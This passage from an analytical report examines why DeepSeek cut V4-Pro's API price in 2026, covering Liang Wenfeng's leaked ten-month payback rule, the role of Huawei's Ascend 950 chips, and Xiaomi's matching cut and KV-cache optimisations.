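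DeepSeek could keep its costs down by serving text slowly. In 2025 its models generated 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, well below any speed in the table. But the benchmarks run chips at a steady full load, whereas a real service has quiet hours, and a B200 that sat idle half the time would lose money on the basic test. US export controls also bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, so DeepSeek's own chips were probably older and less efficient.

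The software also improved over the summer, so the later figures may understate what V4-Pro cost in May. Nvidia has an interest in this point, and DataCenterNews reports that it cites SemiAnalysis's results to argue that better software keeps lowering the cost of chips customers have already installed.

Prices at other hosts give a further check, but they varied widely. Doubleword listed V4-Pro at four times the May price, while Tencent Cloud apparently matched DeepSeek in June. By October 11, some hosts charged well below the May price. Baidu charged $0.171 for new input and $0.341 for output, about 60% less, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison of 19 hosts. Its rate for cached input, $0.014, was nearly four times DeepSeek's May rate. Baidu's price does not prove that it covered its costs, because the April version of V4-Pro was old by then, and a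 large cloud company can sell an old model cheaply to attract customers for other services.

### Liang Wenfeng's ten-month rule

On May 20, two days before the announcement, Liang spoke to the incoming investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A 3-hour-44-minute recording later leaked, according to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026), and a Chinese transcript was circulating online by late July.

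DeepSeek has not authenticated the transcript. The fullest version in circulation is a Chinese PDF with a notice that neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the text. Speech-recognition errors have garbled some model names in it. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* is only a selection of questions and answers in English, and it leaves out the remarks on pricing.

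Two reports suggest that the recording is real. On May 22, two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of commercial goals. This is also the main theme of the transcript. According to ChinaTalk, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a further funding round. Neither report confirms what he said about prices.

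In the transcript, Liang calls a price reasonable if DeepSeek could buy a batch of servers on the market and earn back their cost in about ten months. He says the company priced V3.2 and its other models this way. He thinks it could charge more because customers hardly respond to price in this range. He expects that if DeepSeek doubled its rates, customers would use nearly as many tokens and revenue would nearly double.

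Liang gives the same reason for not cutting prices further, saying that customers can already afford the service, so a lower price would bring in little extra use. When someone at the meeting said a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that DeepSeek had room to lower its prices.

He also tells a story about a model he does not name. DeepSeek set a high price at first because it feared too much demand, and the price disappointed its staff. When it later cut the price to a quarter, employees cheered in the company's group chat. This fits V4-Pro, whose high launch price DeepSeek had attributed to a shortage of computing capacity. If he did mean V4-Pro, he was treating the lower price as settled while customers still expected the discount to end on May 31.

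### What a ten-month payback implies

Liang told the investors to expect about five years from Nvidia's chips and at most three from Huawei's, so a server that pays for itself in ten months would earn considerably less over its life with Huawei chips. For example, a server that costs 100 and earns 10 a month would earn 600 over five years, or six times its cost, which is the multiple Liang gives. Over three years it would earn 360, or 3.6 times its cost.

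In the transcript, Liang does not say whether electricity, data-center space and staff come out of the 10 a month, or how busy he expects the servers to be. A server that would pay for itself in ten months at full load needs twenty if it is idle half the time.

The sixfold return is close to DeepSeek's 545% margin of 2025, when theoretical revenue was 6.45 times cost, and Beliūnas takes this as a sign that the transcript is authentic. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek based the earlier figure on rent, which includes the owner's costs and profit, while Liang's rule starts from the purchase price. The sixfold return also depends on the hardware lasting five years. And anyone fabricating a transcript could have started from the published 545%.

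If the May price met the ten-month rule, a server selling the same number of tokens at the list price, which was four times as high, would pay for itself in two and a half months and bring in 24 times its cost over five years. For every $1 of hardware cost, DeepSeek would make a profit of $23 at the list price and $5 at the May price, so it would have to sell 4.6 times as many tokens at the May price to earn the same profit.

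Liang's view of demand makes such an increase unlikely, at least as a response to price. It also fits poorly with his account of the launch, because a high price can hold back demand only if customers respond to it. He may have meant that they respond at 24 yuan per million output tokens but hardly at all around 6. Customers could also switch to the much cheaper V4-Flash at launch, so a high price for V4-Pro could protect its scarce capacity even if customers used as many tokens overall as before.

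### Why DeepSeek kept the low price

V4-Pro's design explains how DeepSeek could afford the May price, but not why it cut the price. Some analysts attribute the cut to lower costs. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that DeepSeek had made the model more efficient and that the price reflected this rather than a temporary marketing campaign, according to Techzine's *DeepSeek puts downward pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google pricing*. But V4-Pro had the same design on April 24, when it cost four times as much for new input and output. The design also doesn't explain the launch price for output, which was eight times V3.2's, although V4-Pro uses only a third more parameters per token.

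More capacity would explain the change better. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of them had arrived in the previous month or two. A company that uses a high price to ration a scarce service can lower it once more chips arrive. But DeepSeek was still limiting simultaneous requests to V4-Pro in early June, which suggests capacity remained tight. DeepSeek has not said whether additional chips from Huawei played a part.

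DeepSeek may also have cut the price to gain market share. Customers could switch to V4-Pro easily because DeepSeek accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, as The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent* pointed out. Liang expected competing models to end up differing only in cost, timing and user experience, according to kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, an essay on the transcript. That view would give DeepSeek good reason to become known for low prices.

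Liang has long denied that he cuts prices to win customers. In a July 2024 interview, translated by MR Online, he said that DeepSeek based its prices on its costs and hadn't expected to start a price war. He said he didn't want to sell at a loss or make excessive profits, and described V2's price as slightly above cost. The ten-month rule allows a much larger profit than that, unless he was including more costs in 2024.

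DeepSeek's behavior partly supports him. According to the transcript, the company has no sales or customer service staff for its API. If it were spending heavily to gain market share, it would probably have hired some.

Open weights give DeepSeek a more specific commercial reason to keep the price low, because other companies can host the model too. Liang argues in the transcript that a ten-month payback leaves those hosts no profit, since they cannot run the model as cheaply. He thinks Alibaba's or Tencent's costs might be several times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek aimed for a hundredfold return, he says, a host with twenty times its costs could still undercut it.

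By the same logic, the list price was risky because rivals could undercut it. At the May price, DeepSeek earned six times its hardware costs, but a host with hardware costs five times as high would lose money after paying for electricity and staff. At the list price, that host could charge half as much as DeepSeek and still earn more than twice its hardware costs. Baidu's October price casts some doubt on Liang's claim about his rivals' costs, but if other hosts could run the model more cheaply than he thought, DeepSeek would have had even more reason to cut its price.

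The third possible motive is the funding round. When DeepSeek announced the price, TMTPost put the round at 70 billion yuan ($10 billion), at a valuation of $45 billion before the new money. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about $52 billion including the new money, according to Beliūnas, who cites a regulatory filing. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan. The other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and the internet companies JD.com and NetEase. Heavy use of a cheap flagship model could have made DeepSeek look more important to investors.

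The timing does not support this reading well. DeepSeek introduced the discount on April 25, almost four weeks before Liang's May 20 meeting, and the people he spoke to there were already joining the round, according to Beliūnas. Giving up three quarters of the revenue per token would also be an odd way to impress investors who cared about sales. The round did make a low price easier to sustain. DeepSeek was under far less pressure to earn revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public, according to The Decoder.

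The funding round is also a reason to treat Liang's account with some caution. He told the investors he wanted to spend their money on chips as fast as he could buy them, since a chip would pay for itself in ten months while money in the bank earned about 2% a year. The pricing rule was part of his case for this spending, and he had an interest in presenting DeepSeek's low prices as highly profitable.

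## Whether Huawei's Ascend 950 chips explain the cut

DeepSeek linked V4-Pro's price to Huawei's chips on the day it released the model. It said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026), DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply in the second half of 2026, when Huawei was due to launch large numbers of Ascend 950 supernodes, which combine many AI chips into a single machine. Four weeks after the release, DeepSeek made the 75% cut permanent.

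Many commentators attributed the cut to the chips. PupuWeb, a technology site, called it "a direct result" of the planned supernodes. *The Nvidia Tax is Real*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, argued that DeepSeek had moved its entire infrastructure to Ascend 950 supernodes, escaped Nvidia's high prices and passed the savings on to customers.

Huawei's chips could lower the price by making each token cheaper to produce, as the forum post argues, or by adding capacity, so that DeepSeek no longer needed a high price to limit demand. DeepSeek's launch statement was about capacity, and DeepSeek did not say that Huawei's chips were cheaper to use than Nvidia's.

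Considerable evidence supports the capacity explanation. Before the cut, DeepSeek predicted that V4-Pro's price would fall once more Ascend 950 hardware was available. The text of its English launch post mentioned neither the hardware shortage nor the expected price drop (DeepSeek (2026)), but both reached foreign readers the same day. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected limited throughput until 950PR supernodes "ship at scale", and Fortune (2026) noted that V4-Pro could become cheaper later in the year.

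### The two Ascend 950 chips

Huawei builds two chips around the same piece of silicon but gives them different memory, because a model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the customer's input many tokens at a time, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. The chips have to read the model's parameters again for each new token, so decoding depends heavily on memory speed.

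The 950PR is meant for prefill and has cheaper, slower memory than the 950DT, which is meant for decoding and for training models. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 950PR was scheduled for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth.

The table compares the Ascend 950 chips with three Nvidia chips. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. A petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, and the figures in the table are for operations on 8-bit numbers.

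| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, gigabytes | 112 | 144 | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 1.4 | 4 | 4 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| 8-bit computing speed, petaflops | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed of links to other chips, terabytes per second | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 950PR may be a little slower than Xu promised. He promised 2 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, but the chip went on sale in March with 1.56, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). Huawei still described it as about 2.8 times as fast as the H20 on 4-bit numbers. That advantage matters less for V4 because V4 stores its experts as 4-bit numbers but multiplies them by 8-bit ones. According to DeepSeek's technical report, existing hardware does this no faster than it multiplies 8-bit numbers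 together.

An analysis quoted in TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026) placed the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but on these specifications that is true only of memory capacity. The 950PR has half the computing speed of either Nvidia chip and less than half the memory speed. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*, which cites Reuters, places the chip ahead of the H20 and behind the H200, which is closer to the specifications. But the H20 reads its memory almost three times as fast as the 950PR, so the H20 may well be the better chip for decoding.

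### Why V4-Pro needs supernodes

A supernode can make up for slow memory by dividing the model among more chips. When the service is busy, the chips have to read nearly all of V4-Pro's experts, which take up almost 800 gigabytes, every time they generate a token for each customer.

If the model ran on eight 950PRs, each chip would hold 100 gigabytes of the model and take about 71 milliseconds to read them, which would limit each customer to about 14 tokens a second. Eight H200s would take 21 milliseconds, for a limit of 48 tokens a second. With 64 of the 950PRs, each chip would hold only 12.5 gigabytes and read them in 9 milliseconds, raising the limit to about 110 tokens a second. Actual speeds differ because these estimates leave out the arithmetic, the KV cache and techniques for writing several tokens per step. Nvidia's chips also benefit from spreading the model out, but they rely on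 it less.

The chips then have to exchange data in every layer. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro can do this during computation, without added delay, if each chip has 1 gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A 950PR would need about 165 gigabytes per second, and Huawei advertises 2,000, so the links are the strong point of its design.

Huawei's 2025 supernode joined up to 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips. The largest one it planned for 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, covers 1,000 square meters and was due in the fourth quarter. A smaller 950 supernode has 1,024 chips.

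### Running V4 on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek and Huawei prepared for the launch together. In early April, TrendForce relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that V4 was months late because DeepSeek had rewritten parts of it with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. On launch day, Huawei engineers said that their whole supernode line, including machines with older chips, could run V4 (Jungco, 2026, *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*).

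Customers did not need Ascend 950 chips to run V4-Pro. For a compressed version of the model, vLLM's setup guide for Ascend lists a minimum of two eight-chip servers from the 2025 generation or four from the generation before. Either setup has about 2,000 gigabytes of memory.

Running a model cheaply is harder than just running it, though. DeepSeek tested its software for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but in April it published only the Nvidia version. It released low-level programming tools for Ascend at the end of September. On October 20 it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its own services, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). It published the Ascend code that it used in production on December 1.

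That last release included DeepSeek's first detailed figures from Huawei hardware. They cover V4.1-Flash, a smaller and later model than V4-Pro, running on the 950DT. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each customer then received 138 tokens a second. At off-peak prices each chip brought in 118 yuan an hour, or $17.60, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

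That was about 37% of what a rival chip earned on the same basis, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. DeepSeek did not name the rival, but TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies it as an Nvidia Blackwell chip. By that article's figures, the 950DT handled about a third as many tokens a second as the Nvidia chip at prefill (26,030 against 77,740) and about 30% as many at decoding.

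The 950DT could still be cheaper for serving V4.1-Flash if it costs less than 37% as much as the rival chip to buy and run. DeepSeek did not give either chip's price, power use or running costs, so nobody outside the company can make that comparison.

Much of the 950DT's performance was also new. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek raised output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second per chip by improving the software and spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. Huawei's chips may therefore not have been economical in May, even if they were by December.

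### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

DeepSeek has never said which chips served V4-Pro at the time of the price cut. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* states that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Ascend, but it gives no source and gets V4's parameter counts wrong. DeepInfer's support for both makes of chip suggests that DeepSeek used a mixture. The December comparison also suggests this, because DeepSeek seems to have run the same service on both.

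The best available figure for DeepSeek's Huawei chips comes from the unauthenticated transcript of Liang Wenfeng's May 20 talk to investors. According to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, Liang says in it that Huawei had allocated 16,000 chips to DeepSeek, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. He does not say whether they were 950PRs or 950DTs, how many had arrived, or whether he counted them in DeepSeek's total of about 20,000 H-series equivalents.

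An allocation of 16,000 chips would be large for DeepSeek. In early 2025, it served a whole day's traffic for V3 and R1 with an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s. If even a quarter of the allocation had arrived by May and DeepSeek had used it to serve customers, it could have significantly increased V4-Pro's capacity.

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to train V4 either, as Gizchina pointed out at launch. The Chinese broker Soochow Securities claimed that DeepSeek used Ascend chips in training V4-Flash and was still adapting V4-Pro's training to Chinese hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of finished V4 models on an Ascend supernode, so the hardware can handle at least that kind of training. The choice of training chips has little bearing on the price cut, however, because a model trained entirely on Nvidia chips can run on Huawei's, and vice versa.

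### How many chips Huawei could supply

Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had sent samples to customers in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year. By early April, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips between them, and prices had risen by about 20%. Tom's Hardware expected even the full 750,000 to fall short of demand.

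The allocation of 16,000 chips that Liang mentioned in May was small compared with these orders. If the chips were all 950PRs, they would be about 2% of the year's target. DeepSeek had probably ordered many more by early December, when a ranking of unclear origin in Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* put it fourth among buyers of Ascend 950 chips, behind China Mobile, ByteDance and China Telecom.

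Export controls created much of the demand for Huawei's chips and limited their supply. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and Beijing has blocked or delayed imports of some of the chips that Washington allows. Capacity, a trade publication, reported in the spring that China had stopped imports of the H20 and that the H200's status was unclear. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) reports that in early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in large numbers.

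The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore has to make the 950PR without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. As a result, SMIC gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer. It has been adding capacity for over a year.

Memory is another constraint. AI chips need stacks of fast memory, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei designed its own memory for both 950 chips, which made it less dependent on foreign suppliers but meant it had to find Chinese manufacturing capacity for the memory as well as the processors.

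No public figure shows how many 950PRs Huawei has shipped. According to data from the research firm IDC, which Exame took from Reuters, Huawei delivered 572,000 AI chips of all kinds to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia delivered 678,000, down 44%. Huawei had planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, so a large part of its deliveries may have been 910Cs.

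The IDC figures contradict Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom Tom's Hardware quoted as saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. They also seem inconsistent with Xu's later statement that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, unless it did so after June.

Supply remained short through the autumn. In late August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Amanda Liang, 2026) reported that customers could no longer buy even the older chip. In September, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Xu later said that supply and demand for AI chips might not balance worldwide until 2029, and perhaps later in China, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*.

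By early December, Huawei said its 950 supernodes were in large-scale commercial use. It was still testing the 950DT supernodes meant for training and expected to ship them in volume around the end of the year. Some companies that had ordered 950DTs in the previous two months faced delivery dates in the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Demand had jumped after the United States tightened its chip controls again in November.

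### Whether the dates fit

The price fell before the supernodes arrived. DeepSeek made its capacity statement on April 24 and introduced the 75% discount the next day, too soon for a large delivery of new machines to explain the change of mind. It made the price permanent on May 22, more than a month before the second half of the year, when it expected the supernodes.

Huawei first publicly showed a real 950 supernode in July, at an AI conference in Shanghai, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Its cloud business began deploying the 950DT in August. It scheduled the commercial launch of its Ascend 950 cluster service for September 30 in China and November 30 abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

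DeepSeek could have received machines before the public saw them. The 950PR was on sale as an accelerator card from March, and Huawei may have supplied some of the computing power that reached DeepSeek in the month or two before May 20. But GameStar's *Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab* reports that in the transcript Liang expects Huawei's supernode only in the third or fourth quarter and calls Huawei's production the bottleneck. So the machines DeepSeek had named in April had apparently not arrived two days before the announcement.

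The forecast in April was that more Huawei 950 supernodes would make V4-Pro cheaper in the second half of the year. Huawei did put the supernodes into commercial use in those months, but DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price on August 17. The increase does not by itself prove that Huawei's chips had no effect, because demand may have grown faster than supply, and the price might have risen further without them.

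DeepSeek could easily have credited Huawei in May, but Reuters reported that the company did not disclose whether a larger supply of Ascend 950s was behind the cut. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a company that depends on scarce chips may have good reasons not to discuss them.

### Whether Huawei's chips were cheaper

The claim that Huawei's chips made each token cheaper is weaker than the claim about capacity. According to GameStar, Liang told the investors that Huawei's supernode could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but at a higher price, and that a difference of 50%, 100% or even 200% would not matter. He said four Ascend 950s were equivalent to one GB300.

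Liang expected Huawei's chips to have a shorter life, which widens the cost gap. If Huawei's system costs 50% more for the same work and lasts three years instead of five, the hardware costs 2.5 times as much per year of service. If it costs 100% more, with the same lifespans, the yearly cost is 3.3 times as much.

These are rough remarks from a leaked conversation, and DeepSeek cannot freely buy the GB300s in the comparison. Huawei's chips could still be cheaper than the alternatives DeepSeek could get, such as Nvidia chips from resellers or rented servers. But Liang wanted Huawei's chips because he could not get enough chips of any kind, and nothing in his account suggests that he saw them as a way to save money.

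Better software is another possible reason for lower costs. SemiAnalysis tracked how fast V4 ran on widely used open-source software from launch day to June 6 (day 43), and describes thousands of hours of engineering that made it faster. This work benefited customers of other hosts on chips those hosts already owned. It cannot explain the April 25 discount either, and DeepSeek runs its own software. But by late May, engineers had had four weeks to make V4-Pro cheaper to serve without new chips.

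### Whether DeepSeek priced in the chips it expected

The Huawei explanation could still fit the dates if DeepSeek cut the price because it expected the chips. Companies often set prices with next year's costs in mind, and the timing of the decision gives this account some support. The discount was due to end on May 31, a month before the second half of the year. If DeepSeek expected plenty of capacity by autumn, it would have made little sense to quadruple the price in June and cut it again a few months later. Keeping the low price meant only one summer of tight supply, which DeepSeek could manage by limiting simultaneous requests, as it was still doing in early June.

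The August price increase is compatible with this reply. If DeepSeek had counted on Huawei's chips and received too few, or if demand outgrew the supply, it would have had to raise the price when it had hoped to lower it further. Huawei's statements about shortages in September fit this explanation.

Liang's view that customers hardly respond to price fits the chip explanation less well. If he was right, the cut would add little usage, and DeepSeek could make it without new chips by accepting lower earnings per token. The expected chips would matter much more if the lower price drew substantially more usage.

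The reply is also much weaker than what the commentators claimed, because a company that cuts its price in expectation of more chips has not yet saved anything by using them. It is also hard to tell whether expected supply motivated the cut, since DeepSeek would have expected more capacity even if it had cut the price to win customers or to stop other hosts from undercutting it.

DeepSeek could settle most of this by publishing figures like those it has already released for other models. The most useful figure would be how many chips of each make served V4-Pro each week from April to August 2026. If the total hardly changed between April 24 and May 22, new supply did not cause the cut. If it rose but most of the new chips were Nvidia's, DeepSeek was right about capacity, but commentators were wrong to credit Huawei's chips.

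To show that Huawei's chips lowered costs, DeepSeek would also have to publish what it paid for each make of chip and how many V4-Pro tokens each produced per hour. Testing the claim that it set the price in anticipation of future deliveries would require internal information about the delivery schedule it had from Huawei in May and the price it planned to charge if the chips came late.

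## Price cuts by Xiaomi and other Chinese companies, May and June 2026

Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, was the first large company to match DeepSeek's price. It lowered the rates for both MiMo-V2.5 models at midnight on May 27, four days after DeepSeek's announcement, and called the change permanent in its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026). The larger model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, has open weights and is somewhat smaller than V4-Pro. It has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them per token, according to Xiaomi.

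On the same day, Xiaomi stopped charging double for requests longer than 256,000 tokens. The table gives the rates for MiMo-V2.5-Pro in yuan per million tokens.

| | Old rate, up to 256,000 tokens | Old rate, above 256,000 tokens | Rate from May 27 | V4-Pro, May price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Cache miss | 7 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Output | 21 | 42 | 6 | 6 |

The rates for cached input and output come from etnet's *小米MiMo-V2.5系列大模型API永久降價，減幅最多99%，全球同步調整* (2026). The old cache-miss rates are calculated from etnet's figure for the smallest reduction, 57%, which is a fall from 7 yuan to 3, and from the doubling of the other two rates for long requests.

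Xiaomi also matched the prices of DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash. Xiaomi's price card, *MiMo-V2.5*, lists the smaller MiMo model at 0.02 yuan for a cache hit, 1 yuan for a miss and 2 yuan for output. The dollar prices are also identical to DeepSeek's, at $0.0028, $0.14 and $0.28. Xiaomi almost certainly copied DeepSeek's price list, because two companies with different models and hardware are very unlikely to arrive at the same six prices in yuan independently.

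### What fell by 99%

Xiaomi advertised price cuts of up to 99%. Some reports, including the South China Morning Post article *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), applied that figure to the whole MiMo-V2.5 model. Only the price of cached input in requests above 256,000 tokens fell that far, from 2.8 yuan to 0.025. Output prices fell by 71% for shorter requests and 86% for longer ones, and new input prices fell by 57% and 79%, respectively.

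The day of programming work described earlier, with 9 million cached input tokens, 1 million new ones and 200,000 tokens of output, cost 23.8 yuan (12.6 + 7 + 4.2) at the old rates for shorter requests. From May 27 it cost 4.425 yuan, a saving of 81%. If every request had been above 256,000 tokens, the old bill would have been 47.6 yuan and the saving 91%.

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, the same work cost 25.8 yuan at its launch price, slightly more than at Xiaomi's old rates for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Two days later, after DeepSeek's April cuts, Xiaomi's model cost more than five times as much as V4-Pro. DeepSeek's discount had an end date, so Xiaomi could wait for it to expire, until DeepSeek made it permanent on the night of May 22.

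Xiaomi also gave subscribers to its fixed-quota Token Plan five to eight times as much use for the same fee, roughly in line with the fall in the bill above.

### How Xiaomi made old text cheaper to store

Xiaomi attributed the cut to better engineering and published the details in *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*. Most of the work concerned the KV cache.

Sixty of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 70 layers use sliding window attention, which covers only the latest 128 tokens. The other 10 cover the whole text. For a text of 100,000 tokens, 70 ordinary layers would need 7 million cache entries. Xiaomi's design needs 10 × 100,000 + 60 × 128, or about 1 million, which is about a seventh as many. Attention computation falls by about the same factor.

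At first Xiaomi got little of this benefit, because the open-source software it used to run the model stored every token for every layer. Xiaomi rewrote the software to keep two stores, one for the layers that need every token and one for the layers that need only the last 128.

This made it harder to tell whether a customer's text was in the cache. The cache might still hold the full layers' entries for a long opening passage after the system had deleted the sliding layers' entries for the end of that passage. If the model continued from the end of the passage, it would read invalid data. Xiaomi's software therefore counts a match only up to a point where the cache has the entries both kinds of layer need, and processes the rest again.

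Xiaomi keeps the cache in the memory and solid-state drives of the machines that already hold its AI chips, so it pays nothing extra for storage hardware. These machines fail almost daily, but Xiaomi keeps only one copy of the cached data because it can recompute whatever it loses. With more room, it can also keep each customer's text for longer. It reports that 93% of input hits the cache on average with the better agent programs, and 95% or more for heavy users.

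Other changes made new input cheaper to process. Xiaomi spread the model's experts over half as many chips in the input stage, which improved performance by about 40%. Sending requests to machines that already held the relevant text raised the input each machine could handle by about 30%, and fixing a conflict in the operating system's memory settings added about 10%. If these gains multiply, each machine can handle about twice as much input as before, which would halve the cost. Xiaomi cut the price of new input by 57% for shorter requests, so these changes could account for most of that cut.

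Engineering less clearly explains the cut in the output price from 21 yuan to 6. Xiaomi reports that an improved method of predicting several tokens at once generates the first 128 tokens of an answer 2.3 times as fast and the next 128 tokens 1.5 times as fast. It also fitted about five times as much cached text into the chips' memory, which lets each chip serve more customers at once. But it gives no overall figure for the cost of output, and no costs in yuan.

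Dropping the surcharge for long requests is the hardest change to explain by cost. In Xiaomi's own tests, a machine processed new input only about 12% as fast after a million tokens as after almost none, so the same input took about eight times as much machine time. The 100% surcharge was already less than the extra cost in such cases. Requests that long may be rare enough to keep the average cost low. But DeepSeek has no surcharge for length, so Xiaomi could not match its prices at every length without dropping its own.

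### Whether Xiaomi could afford DeepSeek's price

Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, also attributed the new price to cheaper storage and reuse of the KV cache. She claimed that Xiaomi could break even at that price with its servers at nearly full load.

That is a much weaker claim than Liang Wenfeng's ten-month payback. Luo was describing the same prices but did not claim they were profitable. A real service has quiet hours, so a company that needs a nearly full load to break even will usually lose money.

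DeepSeek does seem to have lower costs. Xiaomi ranks its models second to DeepSeek's V4 models in how little cache they need, yet it charges the same for cached input. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has fewer parameters than V4-Pro but stores most of them at eight bits each, so they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, while V4-Pro's four-bit experts take up nearly 800. Luo and Liang may also have counted different costs, since neither gave a full list. If both were roughly right, Xiaomi is where Liang told investors competitors would be, making no profit at DeepSeek's price because its costs are higher.

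In April, Luo had warned AI companies against blind price wars before they had sustainable businesses, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). Her break-even claim answers the objection that Xiaomi had now joined such a war, because a company that covers its costs is not cutting prices blindly. But the claim depends on keeping the servers busy, and a low price was one way for Xiaomi to do that.

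Xiaomi's net profit fell 43.1% in the first quarter, Caixin reported. The figure covers the whole company, including phones and cars, and the quarter ended almost two months before the price cut, so the cut did not cause the fall. But Xiaomi accepted lower revenue per token when its profit was already down.

Xiaomi's engineering work and its response to DeepSeek both help explain the price cut. Xiaomi could not have rebuilt its cache software in the four days after DeepSeek's announcement, so it must have begun lowering its costs well before. Those savings made a large cut possible, while DeepSeek's price list explains the timing and the exact prices Xiaomi chose.

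### Use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro after the cut

Daily use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on OpenRouter rose 111% after the announcement, according to Caixin. OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles.

Even a doubling of use would not have made up for the lower price. With the mix of tokens in the example above, 2.11 times as many tokens at 19% of the old price bring in 39% of the old revenue. To keep revenue the same, use would have had to rise to more than five times its old level. This roughly fits Liang's view that lower prices brought in little extra use.

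However, the 111% figure is weak evidence of the effect of price, because it covers a very short period and Caixin gives no figure for the following weeks. Many of the new users may have switched from other models, which is easy because Xiaomi's API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and easier still through OpenRouter. A company can gain a lot of use this way even if customers overall buy hardly any more tokens.

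On April 28 Xiaomi began a program that offered developers 100 trillion free tokens. It handed out the last of them on the afternoon of May 26, eight hours before the new prices took effect. Some developers who lost their free supply may have moved to OpenRouter and paid for tokens there. At midnight Xiaomi also reset every subscriber's quota, which would have drawn some use back to its own platform.

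OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. Its customers used 14.19 trillion tokens on Chinese models in the first week of June, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), or about 2 trillion a day. Xiaomi alone had been giving away an average of 3.5 trillion tokens a day. Its chief financial officer, Lin Shiwei, said that 30% of the company's API use came from paying subscribers, more than half of them overseas. Xiaomi has not said how that use changed after May 27.

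Some people in the industry think customers care more about price than Liang thinks they do. Jia Anya, who heads a line of AI agents at the Chinese company SenseTime, said that businesses were very sensitive to price increases of 20% to 30%, according to *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a Caixin report in The Business Times. She was describing price increases, and customers may react less to a cut in a price they can already afford.

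### The cuts at Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance

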